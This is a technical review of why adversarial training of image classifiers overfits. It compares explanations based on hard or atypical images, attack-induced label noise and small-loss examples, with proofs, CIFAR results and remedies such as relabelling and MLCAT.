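Liu and colleagues also proved that hard training data raise robust error in a simple model. Its data come in two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and in several modes. In mode k, the points of each class scatter around a centre at distance rₖ from the boundary:

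x = y · rₖ · η + noise

Here η is a fixed unit vector, and the noise is standard Gaussian. A smaller rₖ makes the two classes overlap more, so the mode is harder. A linear classifier trains on points from only one mode but is tested on points from every mode. At test time, an attacker may move each point by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

The proof first shows that adversarial training turns the classifier towards the direction that separates the training points by the widest margin. When the data have far more dimensions than there are training points, this direction very probably has an exact formula. The robust test error then depends on how closely the learned direction lines up with η:

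R = Σₖ pₖ · Q(rₖ · g(r) − ε), with g(r) = √(C₁ − 1/(C₂r² + remainder))

In this formula, r is the value for the training mode, pₖ is the share of mode k in the test data, and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The alignment g is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and η. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the noise in the training points but not on r or ε. Since g grows with r, training on an easier mode gives a better-aligned classifier and a lower error.

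In this example, C₁ = 1, C₂ = 2, ε = 0.5 and the remainder is ignored. Half the test data come from a hard mode (r = 1) and half from an easy one (r = 3).

| Training mode | Alignment g | Robust error on the hard mode | Robust error on the easy mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (r = 1) | 0.707 | 41.8% | 5.2% | 23.5% |
| Easy (r = 3) | 0.972 | 31.9% | 0.8% | 16.3% |

The classifier trained on easy points does better even on hard test points. The gap between the two averages is 7.2 points here and would be 4.5 with no attack (ε = 0). Liu and colleagues prove that the gap always grows with ε under the theorem's conditions, which fits the finding that robust overfitting gets worse with larger ε.

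The theorem has a narrower scope than the experiments. It describes only the classifier at the end of training, so it can't account for the rise and fall in test accuracy. It also compares training on hard points alone with training on easy points alone, and doesn't cover adding hard points to easy ones. The widest-margin direction is the same with and without the attack, so in this model adversarial and ordinary training produce the same classifier, and ε matters only at test time. The theorem therefore gives a reason why hard examples are worse training data, but doesn't explain why fitting them late should harm adversarial training in particular.

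### Hard data and sharper functions

For nonlinear networks, Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is small, a small perturbation can't move the output far. The theorem puts a floor under the constant. Leaving aside constants and a logarithm, the floor is proportional to γ · √(nm/b) for a network with b parameters that trains on n images of m dimensions, where

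γ = σ² + h² − C

The first term, σ², is the variance of the label given the image, and it represents difficulty. The second, h, is a lower bound on how much the attacker can vary the output around a training image, and it never decreases as the attacker's budget grows. C is the adversarial training loss, here a mean squared error.

If a network fits labels more closely than their noise allows, its output has to change sharply around individual points. Early in training, C is large and γ is negative for hard groups, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Late in training, C is close to zero for every group. The groups then differ mainly in σ², so the hardest group determines the lower bound.

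Nobody can compute the exact constant for a modern deep network, so Liu and colleagues estimated upper bounds after training on subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Training images | ε = 2/255 (×10⁴) | ε = 4/255 (×10⁴) | ε = 8/255 (×10⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 5.91 | 6.06 | 14.54 |
| Random | 28.98 | 79.96 | 93.63 |
| Hardest | 72.42 | 117.60 | 567.24 |

At a budget of 8/255, the bound for the hardest images is 39 times the bound for the easiest, compared with 12 times at 2/255. During training on the full dataset, the estimate started close to the easy-only curve and ended close to the hard-only curve.

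These numbers agree with the theorem in direction, but they don't confirm it. The theorem gives a lower bound and the measurements are upper bounds, so both could rise while the true constant stayed the same. Also, difficulty in the theorem means that the label is partly random given the image, whereas a photograph can be hard for other reasons, such as an unusual angle.

### Removing the hard images

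Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, removed the hardest images from the full training set step by step, which is closer to normal practice than training on 10,000 hard ones. (The lead author is not the Dong of the memorisation paper.) Their measure of difficulty is learning stability, the share of epochs in which the network classifies the attacked image correctly. They averaged each image's rank over ten runs and called the images with low stability "low-quality". In Liu and colleagues' data, rankings by average loss and by average error correlated at about 0.95, so the two papers probably concern much the same images.

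Dong and colleagues first split CIFAR-10 into a high-quality half and a low-quality half. Adversarial training produced almost no robust overfitting on the high-quality half but far more on the low-quality half. In ordinary training, however, the low-quality half gave higher clean accuracy.

In the removal experiment, taking out the lowest-quality 30% of CIFAR-10 eliminated robust overfitting with PGD-AT, while TRADES required taking out 50%. Robust overfitting usually stayed prominent when the same number of images was removed at random, which rules out the size of the training set as the explanation. This kind of overfitting is unusual because removing data cured it, when the normal cure is to add data. TRADES needed the larger cut even though it usually has the smaller best–last gap, which fits the memorisation account badly.

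As a second control, Lee and colleagues also tried removing easy images. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. Removing the hard images also lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. This suggests why clean accuracy can improve during robust overfitting while robust accuracy falls. Late training may mainly fit hard images, and these may help on clean test images but not on attacked ones. However, robust accuracy began to decline again once Lee and colleagues had removed more than about 20% of the training set.

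They also replaced the labels of the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 (5,000 images) with random ones. Clean accuracy fell, but robust accuracy followed almost the same curve as with the true labels. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy throughout the part of training that they plotted. This is strong evidence that a network learns nothing of general use for robustness from the hardest images. It is less clear evidence that those images harm robustness, a claim that depends on the removal experiments.

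Training can also give hard images less weight without removing them. Liu and colleagues weighted each image by the probability that the network gives its true class under attack. Adding this weighting to a fast form of adversarial training raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. GAIRAT, another method, instead gives more weight to images that PGD breaks in few steps. In tests by Dong and colleagues, this made the network more robust to PGD but less robust to attacks in general. GAIRAT scored 59.51% under PGD-10, compared with 52.07% for PGD-AT, but only 32.34% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.12% for PGD-AT.

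### Which atypical images do harm

Xu and colleagues selected images by their memorisation value instead. These values come from ordinary training, so "atypical" doesn't mean hard under attack. They adversarially trained networks on all the typical images in CIFAR-100 plus none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. At the end of training, the ResNet-18 trained without atypical images scored 92% on clean typical test images and 52% on attacked ones. The one trained with all the atypical images scored 85% and 44%. Adding atypical images did no such damage in ordinary training.

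Their figures also locate the decline. Between the PGD-AT checkpoint with the best robust accuracy and the one with the best clean accuracy, which comes in the last epochs, robust accuracy changed as follows:

| CIFAR-100 test images | Best robust checkpoint (%) | Best clean checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.4 | 21.9 |
| Typical | 59.0 | 51.0 |
| Atypical | 7.7 | 8.3 |

The entire drop in performance is on typical test images, as the memorisation account requires. The table does not show which training images cause the drop, so this is only half of the argument.

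Xu and colleagues think that atypical images do harm only if they look like another class. One of their examples is a plate that closely resembles an apple. A network that memorises this image as a plate may then classify real apples as plates. To find such images during training, they compute a "poisoning score", the highest probability that the network gives any wrong class on the attacked image. They give a low weight to atypical images that the network gets wrong with a high score, while an unusual bird that looks like nothing else in the dataset keeps its full weight. Together with an extra loss term that keeps the classes apart, this weighting held robust accuracy at about 27% while clean accuracy reached 59%.

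Their more direct evidence that the classes mix is shaky. They report that the "cosine distance" between the network's internal representations of different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 as they added atypical images, and take this to mean the classes moved closer. But the formula they print is for cosine similarity, and a fall in similarity would mean the classes moved apart.

Even when they excluded every atypical image, robust accuracy on typical test images dropped slightly as training went on. Something other than memorising atypical images must cause that part of the decline.

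### What else differs between easy and hard images

These subsets differ in more than difficulty. Liu and colleagues note that the easiest images of a class look very similar, while the hardest are much more diverse, and some are ambiguous or mislabelled. A network that trains on 10,000 hard images therefore gets fewer examples of each kind of aeroplane or cat, and more wrong labels, than one that trains on 10,000 easy images.

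Mislabelling is the less serious of these problems. Dong and colleagues inspected samples of their low-quality images and concluded that the images are not simply label noise. They also cite work that found few wrong labels in standard benchmarks. Robust overfitting vanished only after they removed 30% of CIFAR-10, far more than wrong labels could account for. The 77.60% clean accuracy from ordinary training on the hardest images also suggests that these images are not simply mislabelled.

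Diversity is harder to rule out as an explanation. Robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification, so a subset with only one or two images of each kind could be enough for ordinary training but far too little for adversarial training. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why robustness on atypical images fails to carry over to the test set. If they are right, a hard image is a problem because the training set has too few similar images, and adding many more might make it harmless. None of these experiments compares easy and hard subsets that are equally diverse, so they can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of diversity.

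The studies also disagree about whether hard images are harmful at every stage. Liu and colleagues trained networks on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the easiest 20,000, and so on up to the full 50,000. With early stopping, more data improved the best robust accuracy. They conclude that hard images are useful if the training method handles them adaptively. Dong and colleagues also used early stopping, but found that removing the lowest-quality images from CIFAR-10 could slightly raise the best robust accuracy, and that removing 40% of the images lowered it by less than one percentage point.

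The choice of attack may explain much of this conflict. Dong and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, while Liu and colleagues' learning curves appear to use PGD. Dong and colleagues found that training on the full set was about two points better under PGD than training without the lowest-quality 20% of examples, but no better under AutoAttack. Network size also matters. In their tests with wide residual networks at a larger training budget of 12/255, removing these examples helped small networks, helped less as the networks grew, and hurt the largest.

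## The case that adversarial perturbation makes labels wrong

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, turned the memorisation account's idea of unsuitable one-hot labels into a theorem. They argue that attacks introduce label noise even when a dataset's original labels are perfect, and that this noise causes robust overfitting. They had earlier prevented robust overfitting by removing low-quality images, and they developed the new theory partly to explain why that worked.

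### How an attack creates label noise

In this argument, the correct label for an image is a set of probabilities. The probability of "cat" should be near 1 for a sharp photograph of a cat and perhaps 0.8 for a blurred one.

1. The attack changes the image in the direction that lowers the probability of its class. Dong and colleagues first assume that the attacker uses a perfect classifier, one that outputs exactly the probabilities each image deserves. In that case, the attack lowers the deserved probability itself.
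2. Adversarial training gives the attacked image the same label as the clean one.
3. The labels therefore match what the clean images deserved, while the attacked images deserve something else. The distance between these two distributions is a lower bound on the expected share of wrong labels.

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. If an attack changes an image's correct probabilities from 80% cat and 20% dog to 60% cat and 40% dog, the distance is 0.2, so a set of such images has at least 20% label noise.

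For a one-step attack, the steps combine into a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

label noise ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · σₘ/L − (ε²/4) · σ_M − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

Here q is the data quality, the average true probability of the assigned label across clean images. L limits how fast the true probability can change as the image changes, and σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability within the perturbation budget. The last term accounts for sampling error with N images. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, it is only 0.006.

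The first term grows with ε and shrinks as data quality rises. When an image's true probability of having its label is 1, that probability is at its maximum and a small perturbation barely changes it, whereas the same perturbation changes it more for an ambiguous image. The theorem is therefore consistent with two earlier findings, that robust overfitting disappears with small perturbation budgets and with high-quality images.

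The bound has several weaknesses. It rises with ε only up to (1 − q)σₘ/(Lσ_M), after which the ε² term makes it fall. It also assumes that the deserved probability curves in every direction, although many small changes to a photograph don't affect its class. In practice, the attack comes from the network being trained, not from a perfect classifier. Dong and colleagues extend the proof to this case by showing that an adversarially trained network approximates the deserved probabilities, but their argument requires many training images to lie close together. If every image were isolated, the error term for ten classes would exceed 4 at 95% confidence, which would guarantee nothing because two distributions can't be more than 1 apart.

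Dong and colleagues also give a simple example. Suppose a set of identical images all have the same true label with probability 1, and the attack lowers that probability to 0.9. If annotators labelled the attacked images afresh, about 10% would get a different label. Adversarial training keeps the old label on all of them, so about 10% of the labels are in effect wrong. A slight shift can cause a lot of label noise because it affects every image.

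This label noise differs somewhat from the usual kind, in which random wrong labels contradict the labels on similar images and a network has to memorise them as exceptions. In the example, all the labels agree, and a network can fit them just by being too confident. Labels would contradict each other only if the attack made images from different classes look alike, for example by pushing cats towards dogs and dogs towards cats. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any noise in this example, because the clean images have a quality of exactly 1.

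### Ordinary training on attacked images

If wrong labels cause the overfitting, it should appear even when the attack isn't part of the training loop. To test this, Dong and colleagues took 5,000 random CIFAR-10 training images, attacked each one once with a robust network, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on this fixed set in the ordinary way for 1,000 epochs. With a large perturbation budget, such as 16/255, test error fell and then rose markedly. A network trained on the same images without perturbations did not overfit.

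As a control, they instead added random Gaussian noise to the images with a radius of 80/255, large enough to make the test error comparable, and again saw no overfitting. Degrading the images is therefore not enough to cause overfitting. The perturbation apparently has to point towards other classes, as an attack does.

This is good evidence that attacked images with their old labels are harmful training data in themselves, apart from any instability in the contest between attacker and network. It doesn't show that the labels are wrong by human standards. An attack can add patterns that a network associates with another class but that people ignore, and the fixed set would then mislead the network even though every photograph still showed what its label said. The experiment also used a tenth of the data, no regularisation and a budget twice the usual one. (The rival account based on changing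 perturbations relies on a similar design, with perturbed data from successive checkpoints.)

### A second fall in test error

Some networks show epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. In ordinary training, this often requires a lot of label noise in the training set. If adversarial training creates its own label noise, test error should follow the same pattern, and robust overfitting would be the period when it rises.

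Dong and colleagues trained networks on clean labels for much longer than usual, with a constant learning rate of 0.1. In a fairly large wide residual network, robust test error rose as expected but started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, without falling again, and in a small one it fell throughout. Test error in ordinary training with noisy labels depends on network size in the same way. The experiment also shows that robust overfitting can occur without a cut in the learning rate, given enough time.

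The second fall also appeared with cosine and cyclic learning-rate schedules, but not within 1,000 epochs under the usual schedule of sudden cuts. Dong and colleagues suggest that the very low learning rate late in training delays the fall. The result weakens the view that robust overfitting and double descent are unrelated, but it is only indirect evidence for the label-noise explanation, because other causes could produce the same curve.

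### Relabelling the attacked images

The account suggests correcting the labels of attacked images. The correct labels are unknown, so Dong and colleagues estimate them with a network of the same design that has already gone through adversarial training. They divide its output scores by a temperature T above 1, which makes the probabilities more even, and then average those probabilities with the one-hot label, giving the probabilities a weight of λ.

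On CIFAR-10, the method's selected values were T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. If the first network predicts 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" for an attacked cat, the temperature changes this to 57% and 43%. A weighted average with the one-hot label then gives a target of 65% "cat" and 35% "dog".

Such distillation was not new, and earlier work had used fixed settings of T = 2 and λ = 0.5. Dong and colleagues instead choose the values that give the lowest cross-entropy on attacked validation images. On average, this loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the deserved ones. They tested the method on three datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

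| Dataset (AutoAttack, 8/255) | One-hot labels, best → final (%) | Fixed settings, best → final (%) | Chosen settings, best → final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35 → 41.42 | 48.76 → 46.33 | 49.05 → 48.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79 → 19.75 | 25.77 → 23.58 | 26.36 → 26.24 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20 → 15.40 | 17.86 → 17.18 | 18.29 → 18.39 |

The best–last gap on CIFAR-10 shrank from 5.93 points to 0.25, and final clean accuracy was only 0.4 points lower. With TRADES the gap shrank from 2.97 points to 0.36, and with a larger network from 6.25 to 0.46. The method requires training a second network first.

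The most informative result is that, when Dong and colleagues varied T and λ, the values with the lowest validation loss also best prevented robust overfitting. We would expect this if the mismatch between labels and images were the cause. But all these settings also make the targets less confident, which, as with temporal ensembling, could help even if no label were wrong.

### Overfitting when every label is right

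Theoretical work has found robust overfitting without label noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied linear classifiers on data with many more dimensions than training points. In this data, the first coordinate alone determines the class, and every training label is correct.

The experiments compared training with two kinds of attack. The usual kind may change any coordinate by up to ε, so it can push a point across the true boundary between the classes. At ε = 0.1, it does this to about 8% of the training points, whose labels are then wrong. The other kind, a "consistent" attack, can't change the first coordinate, so all the labels stay right. Avoiding the wrong labels barely changed robust test error. Both attacks led to overfitting, as a classifier fitted with the widest possible margin on the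 training data did worse than one with a penalty on large weights.

Donhauser and colleagues derive exact formulas for these errors in the limit of very large datasets, but their explanation of the cause is a conjecture supported by simulations. They suggest that late in training, the classifier widens the gap between the boundary and the nearest training points by putting small weights on thousands of irrelevant coordinates, which it can do because the data has so many dimensions. An attacker can change all of these coordinates at once and shift the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

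Suppose that the weight vector has length 1, with half its squared length on irrelevant coordinates, and that ε = 0.1. If five coordinates share that half equally, the attack can shift the output by 0.16. If 8,000 share it equally, the attack can shift the output by 6.3, and the classifier has no defence because the output's standard deviation is only 1.

In this model, wrong labels can even lower robust error, as happened when Donhauser and colleagues flipped enough labels to stop an unpenalised classifier from fitting all the data. At large ε, the usual attack had a similar effect and gave better results than the consistent attack. A well-chosen penalty still did best. The researchers also found overfitting on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 3 after removing every image that was slow to fit, but they describe attacks only at test time, so this is weaker evidence about adversarial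 training.

Supporters of the label-noise account can reply that the linear model misses important features of the real problem. Under ℓ2 attacks, a penalty gives the linear classifiers almost no benefit, but image networks do overfit. Overfitting also raises the linear model's clean error, whereas clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually improves during robust overfitting.

Li and Li's model in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* deals with clean accuracy better. It assumes that the two classes are more than two perturbation budgets apart, so no attacked image can belong to the wrong class. They then describe a classifier that works as follows:

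- Within the budget of a training image, it gives that image's label.
- Everywhere else, it gives the answer of an ordinary classifier that is accurate but not robust.

This classifier is perfect on attacked training images and accurate on clean test images, but it fails on attacked test images. It needs about N × D more parameters than the ordinary classifier, for N training images of D dimensions. In the worst case, the number of parameters needed for a classifier that is robust everywhere grows exponentially with D. Memorising may therefore take far fewer parameters than learning to be robust.

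To show that training can lead to such a solution, Li and Li analyse a small convolutional network. Each input has one patch with a signal that reveals the class and other patches of random noise, and the attack can weaken the signal almost to nothing. The network first learns the signal. Its progress then stalls because little signal is left in the attacked inputs, and it starts to memorise the noise patches of individual training inputs, which doesn't help it classify new ones. Li and Li prove that the final robust test error is about one half or more, but they don't prove that it was ever lower.

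In a simulation with 20 training inputs, the network reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, 98.5% clean test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. However, the perturbation budget equalled the strength of the signal, so the attack could erase the signal completely. Without the signal, either class is equally likely, so the input's one-hot label is noisy in the sense that Dong and colleagues mean. The theorem avoids this problem by keeping the budget slightly smaller than the signal.

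These models show that label noise isn't necessary for robust overfitting. They don't show that it is absent from real images, or harmless there. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a result for regression in which noise does matter. If the clean labels have noise variance σ², and a function with Lipschitz constant K has training error R on clean inputs, then

robust test error − robust training error ≥ σ² − (√R + Kε)²

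With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.01 and Kε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. A smooth function that fits noisy data too closely must therefore do worse on new data under attack. When σ² is zero, the bound does not guarantee any gap. However, the result concerns noise in the original labels, and it establishes a gap between training and test error, not a decline over time.

*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that some large networks can fit every attacked training image and still generalise robustly, provided that the data are good enough, the classes are well separated and the perturbations are not too large. The proof does not show that training finds such a network.

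### Whether people still recognise attacked images

Researchers usually assume that a change of 8/255 is too small to alter what a photograph shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained a network that reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three people and GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the network had misclassified.

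Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The attack had made these images look like something else, while in the others it had mostly hidden the object. On average, the three people were about 25 points less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so the difficulty of the original photographs can't explain most of their errors.

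If people correctly classified every image the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. This supports the claim that attacks at the usual budget make some labels wrong, though most images remain recognisable.

The study is small, and all three people belonged to the research team. The attacks targeted an unusually robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work that found such attacks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks, so the share of invalid images could be lower for the less robust networks used in most studies of robust overfitting. They report preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce invalid images too, but they mainly studied test images. They didn't measure how far each training image's deserved probabilities shift, which is the quantity in the label-noise theorem.

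Later evidence is weaker. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing a lecture audience only two attacked images, a house and a sea. Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience mostly took the house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people could tell that an image had been altered more than 80% of the time at 8/255. But people can notice an alteration and still recognise the class, so this result is little evidence of wrong labels.

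### When better labels help

If bad labels cause robust overfitting, labels from a more robust network should prevent it. Adversarial distillation tries something similar by training a student network to match a robust teacher's predictions on attacked images. The results are inconsistent, and a more robust teacher can produce a worse student.

Lee and Chung, in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the problem to images that a student can't learn robustly. They trained 60 networks of each design, using six methods and ten random seeds, and listed the training images that all 60 got wrong at their best checkpoints. There were 5,217 such images for ResNet-18, 8,979 for a smaller network and 1,559 for a large one. If the labels of these images were simply wrong, the number should depend less on the size of the network. (Part of the difference may arise because large networks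 have memorised more images by their best checkpoint.)

Their theory supports the same point without any wrong labels. Some inputs have a feature the student can learn and the rest have one it can't, but both features reveal the true class. A teacher that can use both is correctly confident about all the inputs. The student can match this confidence on the unlearnable inputs only by memorising noise, which ruins its robustness. If the teacher is instead uncertain about those inputs, the student can match it without memorising them. Plain adversarial training fails in the same way as training with the confident teacher, but only when unlearnable inputs are present.

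Lee and Chung then compared two public robust networks as teachers on CIFAR-10, each with five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions, which is higher when the probability is spread over more classes.

| Teacher | Entropy on unlearnable images | Student's average fall in robust accuracy (points) | Student's average final accuracy, AutoAttack (%) |
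|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.059 | 7.23 | 40.68 |
| Uncertain | 1.882 | 0.53 | 50.59 |

The two teachers differ in other ways, so the table alone can't isolate the effect of uncertainty. But across a wider set of public networks, the student's final robust accuracy correlated strongly with the teacher's entropy on these images and negatively with the teacher's own robust accuracy. Lee and Chung also built training sets by replacing up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, robust overfitting worsened both in plain adversarial training and with a confident teacher, but the student of an uncertain teacher stayed stable.

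New labels therefore prevent robust overfitting if they are uncertain for the images the student can't learn. Replacing one-hot labels with a strong network's predictions isn't enough. This may be why the relabelling method of Dong and colleagues works so well. Its first network has the same design as the second, so the two are likely to be uncertain about the same images.

The finding fits poorly with the strict version of the label-noise account, in which the right label depends only on the attacked image and not on the network learning it. Supporters of that version can answer that a robust teacher may be overconfident. The confident teacher's labels were almost one-hot, with an entropy of 0.059, and nobody has checked whether they were correct for the attacked images.

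## The case that small-loss examples and a spreading loss distribution are to blame

In the memorisation and label-noise accounts, robust overfitting comes from images that are hard to classify once attacked. Yu and colleagues instead attribute it to examples that the network fits easily despite the attack. In one version of their paper, they contrast this with the view of Dong, Xu and colleagues.

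### How losses spread at large budgets

The argument starts from CIFAR-10 runs in which robust overfitting appeared only at large perturbation budgets. Yu and colleagues plotted how many training examples fell into each range of adversarial loss during training. Most examples had a small loss when the budget was small, but at large budgets a considerable share had a small loss and a considerable share had a large one. They found the same contrast on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a larger network, and under an ℓ2 limit.

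They describe the distribution at large budgets as "more divergent", meaning only that the losses cover a wider range. They base this claim on the plots and don't calculate a distance between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or any other measure of spread.

This pattern is only a correlation. A larger budget lets the attacker raise losses further, so more examples will have large losses whether or not those losses are related to robust overfitting.

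Yu and colleagues drew two opposite hypotheses from the plots. The first is that large-loss examples cause the overfitting, since the runs without overfitting have few of them. If so, removing them from a large-budget run should make its loss distribution resemble that of a small-budget run and cure the overfitting. The second is that small-loss examples cause it, because a strong attack ought to produce large losses, and an example whose loss stays small doesn't match the strength of the attack. The harm would have to come from this mismatch rather than from small losses in general, because small losses dominate the runs that don't overfit.

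### Removing examples by their current loss

To test both ideas, Yu and colleagues fixed the budget at 8/255 and removed training examples whose current loss fell in various ranges. They describe removal as a special case of the method they later propose, in which any example with a loss below a threshold contributes nothing to the current training step. The image stays in the dataset, so training stops fitting it once its loss falls below the threshold and resumes if the loss rises back above it.

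They removed small-loss examples from the start of training. To keep training stable, they removed large-loss examples only from about epoch 100, shortly before robust overfitting sets in. Losses on CIFAR-10 start near 2.30, the loss from random guessing, so removing large-loss examples from the start would leave a new network with little to train on.

Robust overfitting disappeared without small-loss examples but was still significant without large-loss examples. Yu and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a wide residual network, and under an ℓ2 limit of 128/255.

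Robust overfitting therefore doesn't depend on continued training on examples whose current loss is large. The experiment also counts against blaming the spread of the loss distribution itself, because the network trained without large-loss examples trained on a narrower range of losses and still overfitted. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) summarises the finding as evidence that both small losses and "large differences in loss distribution" cause robust overfitting, but only the claim about small losses follows from the removal experiments.

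Removing small-loss examples from the beginning also changes the first 100 epochs, so the networks in this comparison already differed before the decline began. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) corrected this by training identical networks up to epoch 100 and only then removing the examples with a loss below 1.7. This greatly reduced robust overfitting, so the main result doesn't depend on removing the examples from the beginning. In another run, they kept the images but removed their adversarial perturbations. Robust overfitting remained severe, so the small-loss examples apparently contribute to it whether or not they are perturbed.

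In a further experiment in the 2022 paper, Yu and colleagues separated examples whose loss was already small before the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100 from those whose loss became small only afterwards. They removed each group separately and found that robust overfitting came mainly from the second group, the transformed small-loss examples. This fits the timing of robust overfitting, which usually begins after the first learning-rate cut. It also brings their account closer to the memorisation account than the term "small-loss" suggests, since the network had failed to fit these examples closely for 100 epochs. Their remedy, however, treats all small-loss examples alike.

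### Attacks that become too weak

Their explanation is that the attack budget stays fixed while the network grows more robust, so the same attack raises the loss by less and less. Once the loss on an attacked image has dropped far enough, they suggest, further training on it stops improving robustness and starts to damage it. They say this "might" explain the result.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) give a fuller explanation in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*. They argue that a network has limited capacity, and that training on attacks that have become weak relative to the network shifts more of this capacity to resisting weak attacks and reduces its resistance to strong ones. To check this, they tested the best and last checkpoints of one run against a range of attack budgets. The last checkpoint was slightly better against weak attacks and much worse against strong ones.

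A shift towards weak attacks would help explain why clean accuracy rises during robust overfitting, which the memorisation account has difficulty explaining. A clean image is the limiting case of a weak attack, so such a shift should raise clean accuracy while lowering accuracy under stronger attacks. In the 2022 runs, clean accuracy rose from 82.11% at the best checkpoint to 84.72% at the last, while accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.29% to 44.43%.

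Yu and colleagues' remedy sets a target loss, ρ, and lets the perturbation budget vary. The attacker starts from the clean image and raises the budget in small steps until the loss reaches ρ or the budget hits a ceiling. Early in training, many images need little or no perturbation to reach ρ. Later, the network is more robust, so the attacker needs larger perturbations. Yu and colleagues report that this method avoids robust overfitting.

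This explanation does not easily account for the effect of the perturbation budget ε. If weak attacks are the problem, a larger ε should reduce robust overfitting, but it got worse as ε grew in their own experiments. They answer that an attack with a small budget has little strength to lose. In the 2023 paper they add that robust overfitting first increases with the budget and then decreases. The decrease would be expected if stronger attacks protect the network, but the increase still needs a separate explanation.

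A deeper difficulty is that the attack becomes weak only on the training images. On test images, the same attack at the same budget succeeds more and more often. Saying that the attack has become too weak is therefore close to saying that the network fits its training images much better than new ones, which is part of what needs explaining. It also leaves open why extra fitting should lower robustness on other images, and limited capacity is only one possible reason. Yu's later thesis, *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, presents the small-loss finding as part of how robust overfitting progresses and looks for the underlying mechanism in the features that the network learns.

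### Minimum loss constrained adversarial training

Removing small-loss examples leaves the network with less training data. Yu and colleagues therefore designed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which keeps these examples but raises their loss in each batch of images.

1. Attack every image in the usual way.
2. Compute the adversarial loss ℓ of each one.
3. If ℓ is at or above a threshold ℓ_min, leave it alone.
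4. If ℓ is below the threshold, replace it with a higher, adjusted loss.
5. Average the losses and update the weights.

The threshold is 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 4.0 on CIFAR-100. These correspond to true-class probabilities of about 22% and 1.8%, so "small-loss" covers many examples that the network is unsure of or gets wrong. Yu and colleagues chose these values after trying thresholds from 0 to 3.0 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and from 0 to 5.0 on CIFAR-100. Higher thresholds shrank the best–last gap, but on CIFAR-10 anything above 1.5 lowered robust accuracy, and some runs collapsed.

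They built two versions of step 4. Loss scaling multiplies the loss by ℓ_min/ℓ:

adjusted loss = (ℓ_min/ℓ) · ℓ = ℓ_min

The gradient calculation must treat the multiplier as a fixed number, because otherwise the adjusted loss would be constant and the network would learn nothing from the example. Loss scaling therefore multiplies the example's gradient. With a threshold of 1.5, the factor is 3 for a loss of 0.5 and 30 for a loss of 0.05. Yu and colleagues compare this to learning small-loss examples at a higher learning rate, which they say prevents the network from fitting them.

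This is a strange way to prevent fitting, because the gradient still points towards a lower loss. Consider how hard an example pushes up the network's output score for its true class. For cross-entropy, the push equals 1 minus the true-class probability:

| Adversarial loss | True-class probability | Push in plain training | Push with loss scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
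| 0.5 | 61% | 0.39 | 1.18 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.05 | 1.46 |

In plain training, an example's gradient shrinks as the network fits it. Loss scaling reverses this, so the examples the network fits best have the largest gradients. If this keeps losses high, it presumably does so because such large steps overshoot and the network can't converge, which is quite different from leaving those examples out.

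The other version, weight perturbation, temporarily moves the network's weights to a place where the small-loss examples have a higher loss. It first adds up the losses of all small-loss examples in the batch and takes the gradient g with respect to the weights w. This is the direction in which a change in the weights raises those losses fastest. It then shifts the weights by

v = γ · (‖w‖/‖g‖) · g

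so that the length of the shift is a fixed fraction γ of the length of the weight vector. The adjusted loss of a small-loss example is its loss at the shifted weights, w + v. The shift raises the total loss of the group and doesn't guarantee that every example reaches the threshold.

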